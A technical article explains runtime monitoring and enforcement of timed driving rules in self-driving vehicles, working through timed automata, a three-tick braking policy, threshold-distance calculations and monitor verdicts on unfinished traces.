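# Runtime enforcement of safety rules in autonomous vehicles with timed automata

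## What a runtime monitor and a runtime enforcer do in a self-driving vehicle

Runtime enforcement checks each action of a running system just before it takes effect and changes any action that would break a rule. In a self-driving vehicle, the enforcer is typically a small program between the driving software and the steering, throttle and brakes. If the software commands an acceleration that the rule forbids, the enforcer sends a different command, such as braking. A runtime monitor reads the same signals but only reports violations. Many driving rules concern time, such as how soon the brake must come on after a warning. A timed automaton, which is a finite-state machine with clocks, can express such rules in a form that a program can check.

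The controller is the driving software whose commands the enforcer checks. The enforcer uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, so the controller can be a black box and may contain neural networks.

### The driving loop and where a check can attach

Driving software works in a loop, turning new sensor readings into driving commands as the car moves. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) divides the common modular design into five parts. Localization estimates where the car is from GPS, inertial sensors and LiDAR (a laser range scanner). Perception finds and tracks nearby vehicles and pedestrians, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning sets the car's trajectory. Control turns that trajectory into commands, which *MoDitector* (2025) represents as steering, throttle and brake values at each moment. End-to-end systems instead use a single learned model to map sensor readings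 directly to a trajectory or driving actions.

A monitor or an enforcer can attach wherever one module sends messages to another. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has checks at two of these places. The *Planning Validator*, the last module of the planning stage, can be set to handle an invalid trajectory by publishing it anyway, stopping publication, or publishing the last trajectory that passed. The module is a monitor when it publishes the invalid trajectory with a diagnostic message, and a simple enforcer when it substitutes the older one. At the control stage, the *Control Validator* compares the car's predicted path with the reference path and issues a warning or an error, depending on how far the two diverge.

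Where a monitor or enforcer sits affects which faults it can catch. A check on the planned trajectory can look some way ahead, but it misses faults in the control module, which runs later. A check on the final command covers faults from anywhere upstream, since a software fault can move the car only through the steering, throttle or brake. In an end-to-end system, the final command and the raw sensor readings are almost the only places to attach a check. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) puts the enforcer on both sides of the program, checking inputs before the program reads them and outputs before they reach the outside world.

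Some monitors check the health of the whole vehicle. The robotaxi company Zoox introduced a "robot monitor" that does this across hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026). *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an architecture in which onboard monitors raise an alert when the technical system cannot resolve a problem alone, and a human operator in a remote control centre takes over.

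### Proofs, tests, monitors and enforcers

Verification before deployment means proving that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a requirement in every behaviour it can have. An engineer might prove that a model of an emergency-braking function commands the brake in every reachable state in which the gap ahead is too short. A test run shows only whether the system satisfies the requirement in one particular case. In the simulations of Cheng and colleagues, a test case might be an unprotected intersection with fixed starting positions, speeds and activation times for the vehicles in it.

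A runtime monitor works while the car drives. Cheng and colleagues built a learned monitor for Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, and ran it in the CARLA simulator. It reads the messages from perception, prediction, planning and control, and outputs a score for the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario, and the computation took 2.49 milliseconds. The monitor does not apply the brakes. Its score comes from patterns in past simulations, whereas a monitor that runs an automaton checks a written rule.

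*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive cruise control as an example of enforcement. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead, which drives at a constant 50 km/h. It starts 95 metres back, and its faulty controller commands acceleration at seconds 1, 2, 3 and 9. Without an enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. The enforcer drops the command at second 9 because the gap is then about 79 metres, which is too short for acceleration under the paper's automaton. This and several other interventions keep the gap above the limit.

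A proof that the controller is correct cannot be the only safeguard. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno point out in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that exhaustive verification does not scale to systems of realistic size, and nobody can determine at design time how a machine-learning component will behave at runtime. Sarwar and colleagues note that a system proven correct under assumptions about its environment may still fail when those assumptions do not hold on the road. Tests exercise the real software, including its learned parts, but only in the situations that somebody thought to simulate, and with simplified models of the world. There are far too many possible traffic situations to enumerate.

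Enforcement requires verifying only a small component instead of the whole system. De Niza and colleagues keep their enforcer small and specify its behaviour completely in advance, so exhaustive verification is feasible. If the enforcer passes only safe commands and replaces all others, the whole system stays safe even though most of its code remains unverified. They tried this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for the learned software, which was a reasonable substitute because nobody can model a person's commands in advance either.

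An enforcer can work without information about how the controller chooses its commands, but it still needs trustworthy inputs. To check a rule about distance and speed, it needs values for both, and in a system with learned perception these values either come from the unverified part of the system or do not exist at all. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge.

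### Ticks, traces and safety properties

The theory of enforcement simplifies the driving loop to a series of ticks, or control cycles. In each tick, the system reads its inputs, runs the controller and sends the outputs. The inputs and outputs of one tick form an event. In the cruise-control example, the event at second 9 consists of the measured gap, the speeds and the command to accelerate. Some of the theory uses dense time instead, where an event is a single timestamped action that can occur at any instant. The sequence of events so far is the trace. A policy is a requirement on traces, written as an automaton or a logical formula. With every new event, the monitor or enforcer updates its evaluation of the trace against the policy.

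The policies that matter most here are safety properties. A safety property is a requirement whose violation shows up after finitely many events and cannot be undone. In symbols, if a finite trace $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then so does every continuation of it:

$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg P(\sigma\cdot\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

"Always stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead" is a safety property, because once the gap has been 9 metres, no later driving can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the destination" is not a safety property, because the car might still arrive however long it has been driving, so no finite trace proves a violation. Adding a deadline makes it one. If the car has not arrived when the hour is up, it has permanently violated "reach the destination within an hour". Most timed rules are of this kind, and before the deadline they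 can be neither satisfied nor violated. For example, if the turn signal must come on within five ticks of a decision to change lanes, the rule is in this intermediate condition after three ticks without a signal.

### From halting programs to changing commands

The theory of runtime enforcement began in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. He modelled them as security automata. The automaton receives each step before the program takes it, and the program is stopped if the automaton has no transition for that step. In his standard example, which forbids sending a message after reading a file, the automaton changes state when the program reads a file, and the new state has no transition for a send. Schneider showed that such mechanisms can enforce only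 safety properties, because they can use only what has happened so far in a single execution. They cannot enforce every safety property, however. For example, they cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program halts. They can enforce a limit counted in execution steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the enforcement mechanism as something that transforms a stream of actions, whereas Schneider's automata only accept or reject it. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, much like Schneider's. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both. If the program can produce any sequence of actions, and the mechanism must pass on each action of a valid sequence before it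 reads the next, then all these automata can enforce the safety properties and no others. They still differ in how they can respond to an attempted violation. A truncation automaton ends the run, whereas an edit automaton can repair the stream and let the program continue.

Terminating a misbehaving program protects a computer because a stopped program does no further harm, but a car whose driving software has stopped keeps moving with nobody steering. At 50 km/h, the speed in the cruise-control example, it covers almost 14 metres every second. Even if something brakes the car at 3 m/s², the strongest deceleration Sarwar and colleagues allow, it needs $v^2/2a \approx 32$ metres and more than four and a half seconds to stop. Pinisetty and colleagues rule out both halting the system and delaying its events for systems like this, which interact with their surroundings continuously and never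 terminate. Their enforcer has to produce an acceptable event within the same step.

Inertia also means that the enforcer has to act before the system is near a forbidden state. De Niza and colleagues handle this by restricting the system to a smaller set of enforceable states. A state is enforceable only if some command can take the system from it to another enforceable state by the end of the next control period. A position just inside the drone's fence is safe at that instant, but it is not enforceable if the drone is moving too fast to turn back in time. In their design, if the controller produces no command, perhaps because it is stuck in a loop, a short piece of verified code issues a default command just before the deadline. The drone's default is to hover. A moving car has no equivalent, so its default has to be a manoeuvre that takes time and distance. Hard braking may be a poor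 choice if a lorry is close behind.

### Soundness and transparency

The literature places two conditions on an enforcer that may replace commands. Soundness requires the released trace to satisfy the policy, or at least to have some continuation that does, as with the turn signal after three ticks. Transparency requires the enforcer to release an event unchanged whenever doing so keeps the policy satisfiable.

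Either condition is trivial to meet alone. An enforcer that commands full braking at every tick, starting from a car at rest, is sound for the 10-metre rule as long as the car ahead does not reverse into it, but the car never moves. Ligatti and colleagues note more generally that a mechanism that ignores the program and always outputs one fixed, valid stream of actions enforces any property, though often not usefully. An enforcer that never intervenes is perfectly transparent but prevents no collisions.

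Transparency has a somewhat different meaning in control than in security. Ligatti and colleagues require only that the mechanism preserve executions that already obey the policy, so transparency no longer restricts it after a first bad action. Pinisetty and colleagues apply the condition to each event. After correcting a command, the enforcer must let the next one through if that command is acceptable after the corrected trace. This suits driving much better, since one bad command should not give the enforcer control for the rest of the journey.

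Engineers describe the same tension as one between safety and availability. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good runtime monitor raises safety without lowering availability, and each needless intervention lowers availability. In their work on a collision monitor, Cheng and colleagues compare monitors at a false positive rate of 0.05. At that rate, a monitor connected directly to the brake would brake on about one harmless frame in twenty.

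A formally transparent enforcer can still intervene too often, because transparency is defined relative to the written policy. In the cruise-control example, the requirement is a gap of more than 10 metres, but the automaton already forbids acceleration at 79 metres. An enforcer that drops an acceleration command at that distance is transparent with respect to the automaton, even if a driver would consider the intervention unnecessary. Judging whether it is necessary requires examining the automaton, because no property of the enforcer can settle the question.

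## Writing a driving rule as a timed automaton

An enforcer follows the written rule exactly, including any mistakes in it. For example, a rule might say that a car must brake soon when an obstacle is too close, and keep braking. Before a program can check this rule, an engineer has to give numerical values for "too close" and "soon" and specify when the car may release the brake. A timed automaton can express each of these decisions.

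### Locations, clocks, guards and resets

A finite automaton consists of locations and event-labelled transitions between them. It reads a trace one event at a time and follows the matching transition, so its current location summarises the trace so far. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) added clocks to this model. A clock is a real-valued variable that starts at 0 and grows at the same rate as time. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the transition. A transition can also reset clocks to 0 so that they measure the time since that transition.

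One example has two locations and a single clock $x$. Event $a$ leads from the first location to the second and resets $x$. Event $b$ leads back, with the guard $x<2$. If $a$ occurs at time 5 and $b$ at time 6.5, the clock reads 1.5 and the automaton returns to the first location. If $b$ occurs at time 7.5 instead, no transition applies and the automaton rejects the trace. The automaton expresses the rule that $b$ must follow $a$ in less than two time units. Overlapping delays need more clocks. For example, events $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ might repeat in that order, with $c$ required within one unit of $a$ and $d$ required more than two units after $b$. The second delay starts before the first has ended, so each needs its own clock.

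Formally, a timed automaton is a tuple $(\Sigma, S, S_0, C, E, F)$ of events, locations, start locations, clocks, transitions and accepting locations. Each transition $(s, s', a, \lambda, \delta)$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ on event $a$, with guard $\delta$ and a set $\lambda$ of clocks to reset. Guards compare clocks with rational constants and can combine several comparisons. If the previous event occurred at time $\tau_{i-1}$ and left the clock values $\nu_{i-1}$, then at the next event, at time $\tau_i$, the automaton tests the guard on

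$$\nu_{i-1} + (\tau_i - \tau_{i-1})$$

and afterwards sets the clocks in $\lambda$ to 0. Alur and Dill work with infinite traces, which the automaton accepts if it visits accepting locations infinitely often. At any moment of a journey the trace is still finite, and for finite traces the condition is simply that the automaton ends in an accepting location.

### Clocks that count ticks

Driving software works in ticks, so a clock that counts ticks suits it. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues use such clocks in the discrete timed automata (DTAs) of *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Their main application is a heart pacemaker, which also has to respond to its inputs on time. A DTA is a tuple $(L, \ell_0, \ell_v, \Sigma, V, \Delta, F)$, where $L$ is the set of locations, $\ell_0$ the initial location, $\ell_v$ the trap location, $\Sigma$ the set of events, $V$ the set of integer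 clocks, $\Delta$ the set of transitions and $F$ the set of accepting locations. Each event gives a value of 0 or 1 to every input and output. Guards compare clocks with whole numbers.

The automaton takes one transition per tick, even if nothing in the car's surroundings has changed. Suppose the clocks have the values $\chi$. The automaton looks for a transition that matches the event and whose guard $g$ holds for $\chi$. It then adds 1 to every clock and sets the clocks in the transition's reset set $r$ to 0:

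$$\chi \models g, \qquad \chi' = (\chi + 1)[r \leftarrow 0].$$

The guard therefore tests the old clock value, which is 0 on the first tick after a reset and $k-1$ on the $k$-th. Anyone who writes a deadline has to allow for this difference of one.

Pinisetty and colleagues also require the automaton to be deterministic and complete, so that exactly one transition applies to any event in any state. They complete an automaton by sending any case the engineer left out to the trap location, which means the rule forbids that case even if the engineer omitted it by mistake.

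### The braking policy

The running example is a policy with one input and one output. The input $O$ is 1 when an obstacle is within a threshold distance, and the output $B$ is 1 when the controller commands the brake. The automaton starts in Clear and has one clock, $x$.

| Location | Event | Guard | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (accepting) | $O=0$ | none | Clear |
| Clear | $O=1$, $B=1$ | none | Braking |
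| Clear | $O=1$, $B=0$ | none | Pending, reset $x$ |
| Pending (non-accepting) | $B=1$ | none | Braking |
| Pending | $B=0$ | $x<2$ | Pending |
| Pending | $B=0$ | $x\geq 2$ | Violated |
| Braking (accepting) | $O=1$, $B=1$ | none | Braking |
| Braking | $O=0$ | none | Clear |
| Braking | $O=1$, $B=0$ | none | Violated |
| Violated (trap) | any | none | Violated |

Suppose the sensors first report an obstacle at tick 0 and the controller does not brake. The automaton moves to Pending with $x=0$. At each later tick, it checks the guard before incrementing $x$. The guard therefore uses $x=0$ at tick 1 and $x=1$ at tick 2, and the controller may leave the brake off at both. At tick 3 the guard uses $x=2$, so another event with $B=0$ leads to Violated. The controller must therefore brake by tick 3.

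The trace $(0,0),(1,0),(1,0),(0,0),(1,1),(1,1),(0,0)$, written as pairs $(O,B)$, satisfies the policy. The automaton stays in Clear for one event, spends three in Pending and two in Braking, and then returns to Clear. The fourth event reports no obstacle, but the automaton stays in Pending because the transitions there ignore $O$. One missed detection should not cancel the duty to brake. However, one false detection forces at least one tick of braking, unless the controller is already braking when it occurs.

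A trace that ends in Pending does not yet satisfy the policy, but a later brake command can make it do so. The accepted traces therefore do not form a safety property in the strict sense, although the traces that avoid Violated do. DTAs can express both kinds of requirement. Pinisetty and colleagues consider their method an advance because it covers all regular properties (those a finite automaton can recognise), while earlier work on reactive systems covered only safety properties.

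The clock keeps counting in Clear and Braking, but its value there has no effect because the automaton resets $x$ before testing it again. This leaves only six situations to distinguish: Clear, Braking, Violated, and Pending with $x$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. An engineer could draw them as six locations of an ordinary finite automaton with no clock. Using a clock makes the rule shorter and puts the deadline in one place, where it is easy to change.

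### Deriving the threshold distance

The automaton says nothing about how far away an obstacle must be for $O$ to become 1. Take a car that drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with ticks of 100 ms and brakes that slow the car by 6 m/s². Once the brakes act, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\cdot 6} \approx 33.3\ \text{m}$$

to stop. The policy lets the controller wait three ticks after the first detection, during which the car covers another $0.3 \cdot 20 = 6$ m. Sampling adds up to 2 m, since the car may cross the threshold just after one sensor reading and drive for almost a full tick before the next. The threshold must therefore be at least about 41.3 m.

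This figure leaves out the delay of the brake actuators and the computing time between reading the sensors and sending the command. It also depends heavily on the road surface. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance doubles and the threshold rises to about 74.7 m.

The threshold also depends on a less obvious assumption, that the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes. The policy restricts only $B$, so a controller may accelerate throughout Pending without violating it. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² from the moment it crosses the threshold, it covers 8.2 m and reaches 21.2 m/s in 0.4 seconds. It then needs another 37.5 m to stop, for a total of 45.7 m, and hits the obstacle even though the controller has met the deadline. To prevent this, the engineer can raise the threshold, or add the throttle to the events and forbid acceleration in Pending.

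### Why the policy needs a Braking location

A simpler draft of the policy might omit the Braking location. A brake command would lead from Pending straight back to Clear, and an event with $O=1$ and $B=1$ would leave the automaton in Clear. This draft matches the sentence "brake within three ticks of detecting an obstacle", but it allows a dangerous pattern. While an obstacle stays in view, the controller can repeatedly leave the brake off for three ticks and then brake for one. Each release starts a new count in Pending and the next tick of braking ends it, so the automaton never reaches Violated.

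A car driven this way brakes a quarter of the time and decelerates at 1.5 m/s² on average. From 20 m/s it would need more than 130 m to stop. If it starts braking at the 41.3 m threshold in the worst case above, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

The draft resembles a published pattern that works well for pacemakers. One rule from Pinisetty and colleagues requires a ventricular beat, natural or paced, within a set interval after each atrial beat. A single pulse satisfies this rule, but braking has to last, so the driving automaton needs a location in which releasing the brake is a violation.

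The full policy also has weaknesses. When $O$ returns to 0, the automaton leaves Braking at once, and the next detection gives the controller another three ticks. If the obstacle detector misses one reading in every five, at the wrong moments, the controller can again satisfy the policy with very little braking. Requiring several clear readings in a row before the return to Clear would prevent this. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, require six in a policy for a small racing car.

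The policy can also be too strict. Once the car has stopped in front of a parked lorry, $O$ stays at 1, so the controller is not allowed to release the brake, even to steer around the lorry. In a car park, where something is nearly always within 41 m, the car could hardly move.

### Distances and speeds in the guards

Much of the trouble comes from reducing the car's situation to a single bit, $O$. Another program has to compute $O$, and if it uses a fixed threshold, that threshold is right for only one speed. Valued discrete timed automata (VDTAs) let the rule itself contain the calculation. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) traces VDTAs to work on programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery, and says they add valued signals, internal variables and guard conditions to DTAs.

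Pearce and colleagues define a VDTA as a tuple $(L, \ell_0, F, X, \mathit{In}, \mathit{Out}, \Delta)$, where $X$ is the set of clocks and $\mathit{In}$ and $\mathit{Out}$ are the input and output channels. Their definition has no internal variables and no separate entry for a trap location. A guard can compare two computable functions of the inputs and outputs, or compare a clock with one such function. In the braking policy, the condition $d \leq v^2/2a + 4Tv$ could replace $O=1$, where $d$ is the measured distance, $v$ the speed and $T$ the length of a tick. With the values used above, the threshold is 12.3 m at 10 m/s and 87 m at 30 m/s. The deadline could also depend on speed.

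This change also affects when the car may stop braking. While the car brakes at 6 m/s², the threshold shrinks faster than the distance to the obstacle. If the car brakes early, the distance therefore soon exceeds the threshold again, the automaton returns to Clear, and the controller may ease off the brakes. With the fixed threshold, the car would have to brake to a standstill.

Pearce and colleagues also changed the order of operations within a step. In their VDTA definition, the guard tests the clock value after the tick has added 1, $\chi+1$, whereas a DTA guard tests $\chi$. An engineer who copies the braking policy unchanged from a DTA to a VDTA therefore gets a different rule. The guard $x<2$ fails at tick 2, so the brake must come on one tick earlier. To keep the three-tick deadline, the guard must be $x<3$. The copied rule errs on the safe side here, but copying in the opposite direction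 would extend the deadline by one tick, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m.

Like a DTA, a VDTA receives one reading per tick and has no information about distance or speed between ticks. Sarwar and colleagues address this gap with hybrid automata, whose variables follow differential equations.

### Dense time and discrete time

Alur and Dill preferred real-valued clocks because physical events can occur at any moment, not only at fixed ticks. A fixed time step limits a model's accuracy, and they give an example in which such a model fails altogether. Event $a$ occurs at every whole second, event $b$ follows each $a$ before the next $a$, and the gap between $a$ and $b$ must keep shrinking forever. Real-valued times allow this, with gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If all times are multiples of some fixed step, however small, there are only finitely many possible gaps below one second,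 so the gaps cannot shrink forever and no trace satisfies the rule.

Driving rules do not require anything like this, and for most practical purposes discrete time loses little. In *What good are digital clocks?* (1992), Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli asked what one can conclude about a continuous-time system after showing that it is correct at integer times. Bozga, Maler and Tripakis show in *Efficient Verification of Timed Automata Using Dense and Discrete Time Semantics* that an automaton whose guards use only non-strict comparisons ($\leq$ and $\geq$) has a behaviour in dense time exactly when it has one in discrete time. A property that concerns only the order of events therefore holds in one model exactly when it holds in the other.

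Strict comparisons can break this equivalence. A clock can satisfy the guard $0<x<1$ in dense time, but an integer clock never can. Bozga and colleagues suggest replacing strict comparisons with non-strict ones, which can only add behaviours. If the enlarged automaton satisfies a requirement, so does the original, but if it fails, the failure may come from an added behaviour.

Ouaknine and Worrell studied when discrete time is enough to check that every behaviour of an implementation meets a specification. Roughly, rounding the times in any behaviour of the implementation must give another of its behaviours, and a behaviour must meet the specification whenever all its rounded versions do. An algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton satisfies the first condition, but no algorithm can decide the second for every timed automaton.

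These results matter to an engineer who wants to prove something about a model before deployment, but a program on board a car has to use a digital clock. Altisen, Cassez and Tripakis, in *Monitoring and Fault-Diagnosis with Digital Clocks*, call infinitely precise clocks "not implementable". Their method takes a dense-time specification and a model of the digital clock, and constructs a monitor that is as precise as that clock allows.

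Discrete clocks are also easier to compute with, because they are bounded integer variables. Bozga and colleagues verified a model of a communication chip with 55 clocks in discrete time, but reached 27 clocks with their dense-time method. According to Pinisetty and colleagues, the computation needed to enforce a DTA grows with the size of the automaton multiplied by the largest value of each clock. A finer tick therefore requires more computation, because a deadline of 0.3 seconds is three ticks at 100 ms and 300 ticks at 1 ms. For dense timed automata, enforcement involves a reachability problem that is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for such problems. However, Pinisetty and colleagues had not compared the two approaches experimentally, and they say that lower complexity was not their main reason for choosing DTAs.

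### How much error the ticks introduce

Counting ticks turns a deadline of $C$ seconds into a whole number of ticks. Pinisetty and colleagues calculate this number from the worst-case reaction time (WCRT), the longest time one tick can take on the given hardware. They divide $C$ by the WCRT and round the result down or up:

$$C_{\text{ticks}} = \left\lfloor \frac{C}{\text{WCRT}} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lceil \frac{C}{\text{WCRT}} \right\rceil.$$

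To measure the error, they turn the DTA into a dense timed automaton by replacing each integer clock $v$ with a real-valued clock $v'$ and each deadline in ticks with the original one in seconds. Their theorem states that the two clocks always differ by less than one WCRT:

$$|v \cdot \text{WCRT} - v'| < \text{WCRT}.$$

The proof sketch has two steps. First, errors do not accumulate, because the automaton resets its clocks and starts every count from 0. Second, the largest error within one count is the difference between $C_{\text{ticks}}\cdot\text{WCRT}$ and $C$, which is less than one WCRT because rounding to a neighbouring whole number changes $C/\text{WCRT}$ by less than 1. For the pacemaker, they took a WCRT of 1 ms. Its specification tolerates errors of 5 ms in either direction, so they could round up or down.

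A car has less room for timing error. If every tick lasts exactly 100 ms, the theorem allows an error of almost 100 ms, or nearly 2 m at 20 m/s. Suppose the brake must come on within 350 ms of the first detection. Rounding up gives four ticks, so the brake may come on 50 ms late, after an extra metre of driving. Rounding down gives the three ticks of the braking policy, with 50 ms to spare. Rounding down is therefore safe for a deadline, while a minimum waiting time, such as the pacemaker's minimum interval between two ventricular beats, should be rounded up.

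The theorem compares clock values, so it does not detect a guard that is off by one. In the pacemaker rule about atrial and ventricular beats, the text allows $n$ ticks and the automaton has the guard $v \leq n$. Since a DTA's guard is checked against the old clock value, the automaton accepts a ventricular beat as late as tick $n+1$. The extra millisecond is well within the pacemaker's tolerance, but with the same error in the driving rule, the car would travel another 2 m.

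The bound also excludes the sampling delay, because the count begins only when the software reads the sensor. Up to 100 ms can pass between the car physically crossing the threshold and the first detection. If the 350 ms ran from the crossing, the policy could allow only two more ticks after detection, because three could bring the total to 400 ms.

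## How a monitor reads the trace and flags a violation

A monitor for the braking policy stores the automaton's current location and the value of the clock $x$, and updates both at each tick. For example, the controller never brakes in the trace $(0,0),(1,0),(0,0),(1,0),(1,0)$. The monitor starts in Clear with $x=0$.

| Tick | Event $(O,B)$ | $x$ before | Location after | $x$ after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
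| 1 | (0,0) | 0 | Clear | 1 | policy satisfied so far |
| 2 | (1,0) | 1 | Pending | 0 | brake command due |
| 3 | (0,0) | 0 | Pending | 1 | brake command due |
| 4 | (1,0) | 1 | Pending | 2 | brake command due |
| 5 | (1,0) | 2 | Violated | 3 | policy violated |

From tick 2 to tick 4 the automaton is in Pending, a non-accepting state, but a brake command at tick 3, 4 or 5 would still lead to Braking. Once the controller has missed tick 5, no later command can undo the violation. An enforcer would have changed the fifth event to $(1,1)$.

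A monitor that raised an alarm in every non-accepting location would have done so at tick 2, three ticks too early. It would also raise an alarm whenever the controller took a tick or two to respond, even though the policy allows that delay.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

To separate a pending duty from a violation, a monitor has to consider how the trace could continue. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, define three verdicts on this basis. If $\rho$ is the trace so far and $t$ the current time, the verdict on a property $\varphi$ is

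$$V_\varphi(\rho,t)=\begin{cases}\top\ \text{(satisfied)} & \text{if every infinite continuation after } t \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \bot\ \text{(violated)} & \text{if no infinite continuation after } t \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ ?\ \text{(inconclusive)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final. If a car has to reach its destination within an hour and arrives after 40 minutes, the verdict is "satisfied" whatever happens next. The monitor can never return that verdict for the braking policy, because the controller can always fail at the next obstacle. It returns "inconclusive" at ticks 1 to 4 and "violated" at tick 5.

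"Inconclusive" therefore covers both tick 1, when the controller has no duty to brake, and tick 4, when it has one tick left. The automaton's location distinguishes the two cases. A monitor can also report how soon a final verdict is possible, which *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines both in events and in time. Under the braking policy, a violation is at least four ticks away in Clear, three ticks away after tick 2 of the example, and one tick away after tick 4. It is also one tick away in Braking, where releasing the brake too early breaks the rule at once. The count measures how much slack the rule leaves, not how much danger the car is in, since a car that is braking correctly has a count of one.

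For some rules the verdict is always inconclusive. "Whenever an obstacle appears, the controller eventually brakes" is an example, because it has no deadline. Monitoring such a rule is pointless, so an engineer would want to identify it before building the monitor. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a deterministic timed automaton expresses such a rule, and proves that no algorithm can decide this for nondeterministic ones. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) dates the first results on this problem for timed rules to two 2025 papers, one of which solved it for a timed logic called $T^{lin}$.

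### One table lookup per tick

Because exactly one transition of a DTA applies at each tick, an engineer can compute every possible step in advance. The braking policy has six situations and four events, so a table with 24 entries covers it. The monitor does one lookup at each tick, and neither its memory use nor its computing time per tick grows with the length of the journey. With a VDTA, the monitor must do some arithmetic before the lookup, because the guards compare measured distances and speeds.

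It also helps to mark in advance every situation from which no continuation can satisfy the policy. In the braking policy only Violated qualifies, but combining rules can produce less obvious cases. For example, a second rule, meant to prevent jerky driving, might require the controller to leave the brake off for the next five ticks after releasing it. If the controller releases the brake at tick 10 and an obstacle appears at tick 11, the first rule requires braking by tick 14, but the second forbids it until tick 16. A violation is then certain, and a monitor with the marked table can report it at tick 11, while one that waits for the trap location may not report it until tick 14.

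Determinism also keeps monitors simple in dense time. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) uses only deterministic specifications. Its monitor follows the specification automaton and enters an error location when the system produces an output the specification does not allow. In the paper's light-switch example, the light has to stay on for at least one time unit, so switching it off sooner leads to the error location.

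### When several runs are possible

A nondeterministic automaton can have several transitions for the same event in the same state. It accepts a trace if at least one run is accepting. This makes some properties easy to write, such as "at some point, two brake commands occur exactly one second apart". At each brake command, the automaton either stays in its first location or resets a clock $x$ and moves to a second location, where it accepts if another brake command arrives at $x=1$. One clock is enough because, if such a pair exists, some run resets the clock at the first command of the pair.

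To detect two brake commands exactly one second apart, a deterministic automaton would have to time every brake command of the past second, because it has only one run. In dense time, a second can contain any number of commands, so a fixed number of clocks cannot time them all. Even nondeterministic timed automata cannot express the opposite property, that no two brake commands are exactly one second apart. Alur and Dill proved the general results that deterministic timed automata express strictly fewer properties than nondeterministic ones, and that some timed automata have no complement, meaning that no timed automaton accepts exactly the traces the original rejects.

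Counting time in ticks removes the problem. With ticks of 100 ms, for example, a monitor can record the past second in ten bits. More generally, a DTA with bounded clocks is equivalent to a finite automaton, and any finite automaton can be made deterministic by treating each set of its states as one new state. If the original automaton has $n$ states, the deterministic one can have as many as $2^n$.

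In dense time, a monitor for a nondeterministic automaton has to track every state the automaton could be in. It reports a violation when none of these states has an accepting continuation, which it can check using the rule's own automaton. To report satisfaction, it has to establish that no continuation violates the rule, which requires a second automaton for the negated rule. The 2025 paper proves that no algorithm can compute the verdicts for every timed automaton from the rule's automaton alone. This is because deciding whether the verdict is "satisfied" at the start of a trace would mean deciding whether the automaton accepts every possible trace, which is known to be undecidable.

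A monitor that only has to detect violations of a driving rule does not need the second automaton. An engineer who wants all three verdicts can write the rule in Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL), which has operators such as "always" and "within 30 time units". Software can translate both an MITL formula and its negation into timed automata.

### Tracking sets of states with zones

Grosen and colleagues implemented their method in a tool called MoniTAal, which takes the two automata as input. Real-valued clocks can have infinitely many values, so the tool works with zones, which are sets of clock values described by bounds on single clocks and on differences between clocks, such as $x\leq 30$ and $x-y\leq 5$. The tool stores each zone as a small matrix of bounds, with a row and a column for each clock and for the constant zero.

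Before monitoring starts, MoniTAal works backwards from the accepting locations to find every location and zone from which an accepting run is still possible. During monitoring, it keeps a list of pairs $(q,Z)$ of a location and a zone for each automaton. When an event arrives at time $\tau$, it computes for each matching transition, with guard $g$ and resets $\lambda$, the new zone

$$Z'=\big(Z^{\nearrow}\wedge (x_G=\tau)\wedge g\big)[\lambda].$$

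Here $Z^{\nearrow}$ contains all clock values that can arise from $Z$ as time passes, and $x_G$ is an extra clock that no transition resets. The tool discards empty zones and compares the rest with the precomputed ones. If the rule's automaton has no state left from which it can accept, the verdict is "violated". If the same happens to the automaton for the negated rule, the verdict is "satisfied".

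With exact timestamps, each zone in the list shrinks to a single point. If the automaton is also deterministic, the list has only one entry, and the method does much the same work as the table lookup.

### Violations without a new event

A monitor can detect a violation even when no new event occurs, because a deadline can expire. Grosen and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that every event $a$ must be followed by an event $b$ within 30 time units. Let $a$ be an obstacle warning and $b$ a brake command. The controller brakes at time 10, a warning arrives at time 20, and no further event follows. At time 25 the automaton is waiting for $b$, and the clock $x$, which measures the time since the warning, reads 5. An accepting run from this location exists only while $x\leq 30$. At time 51 the clock reads 31, so the verdict is "violated".

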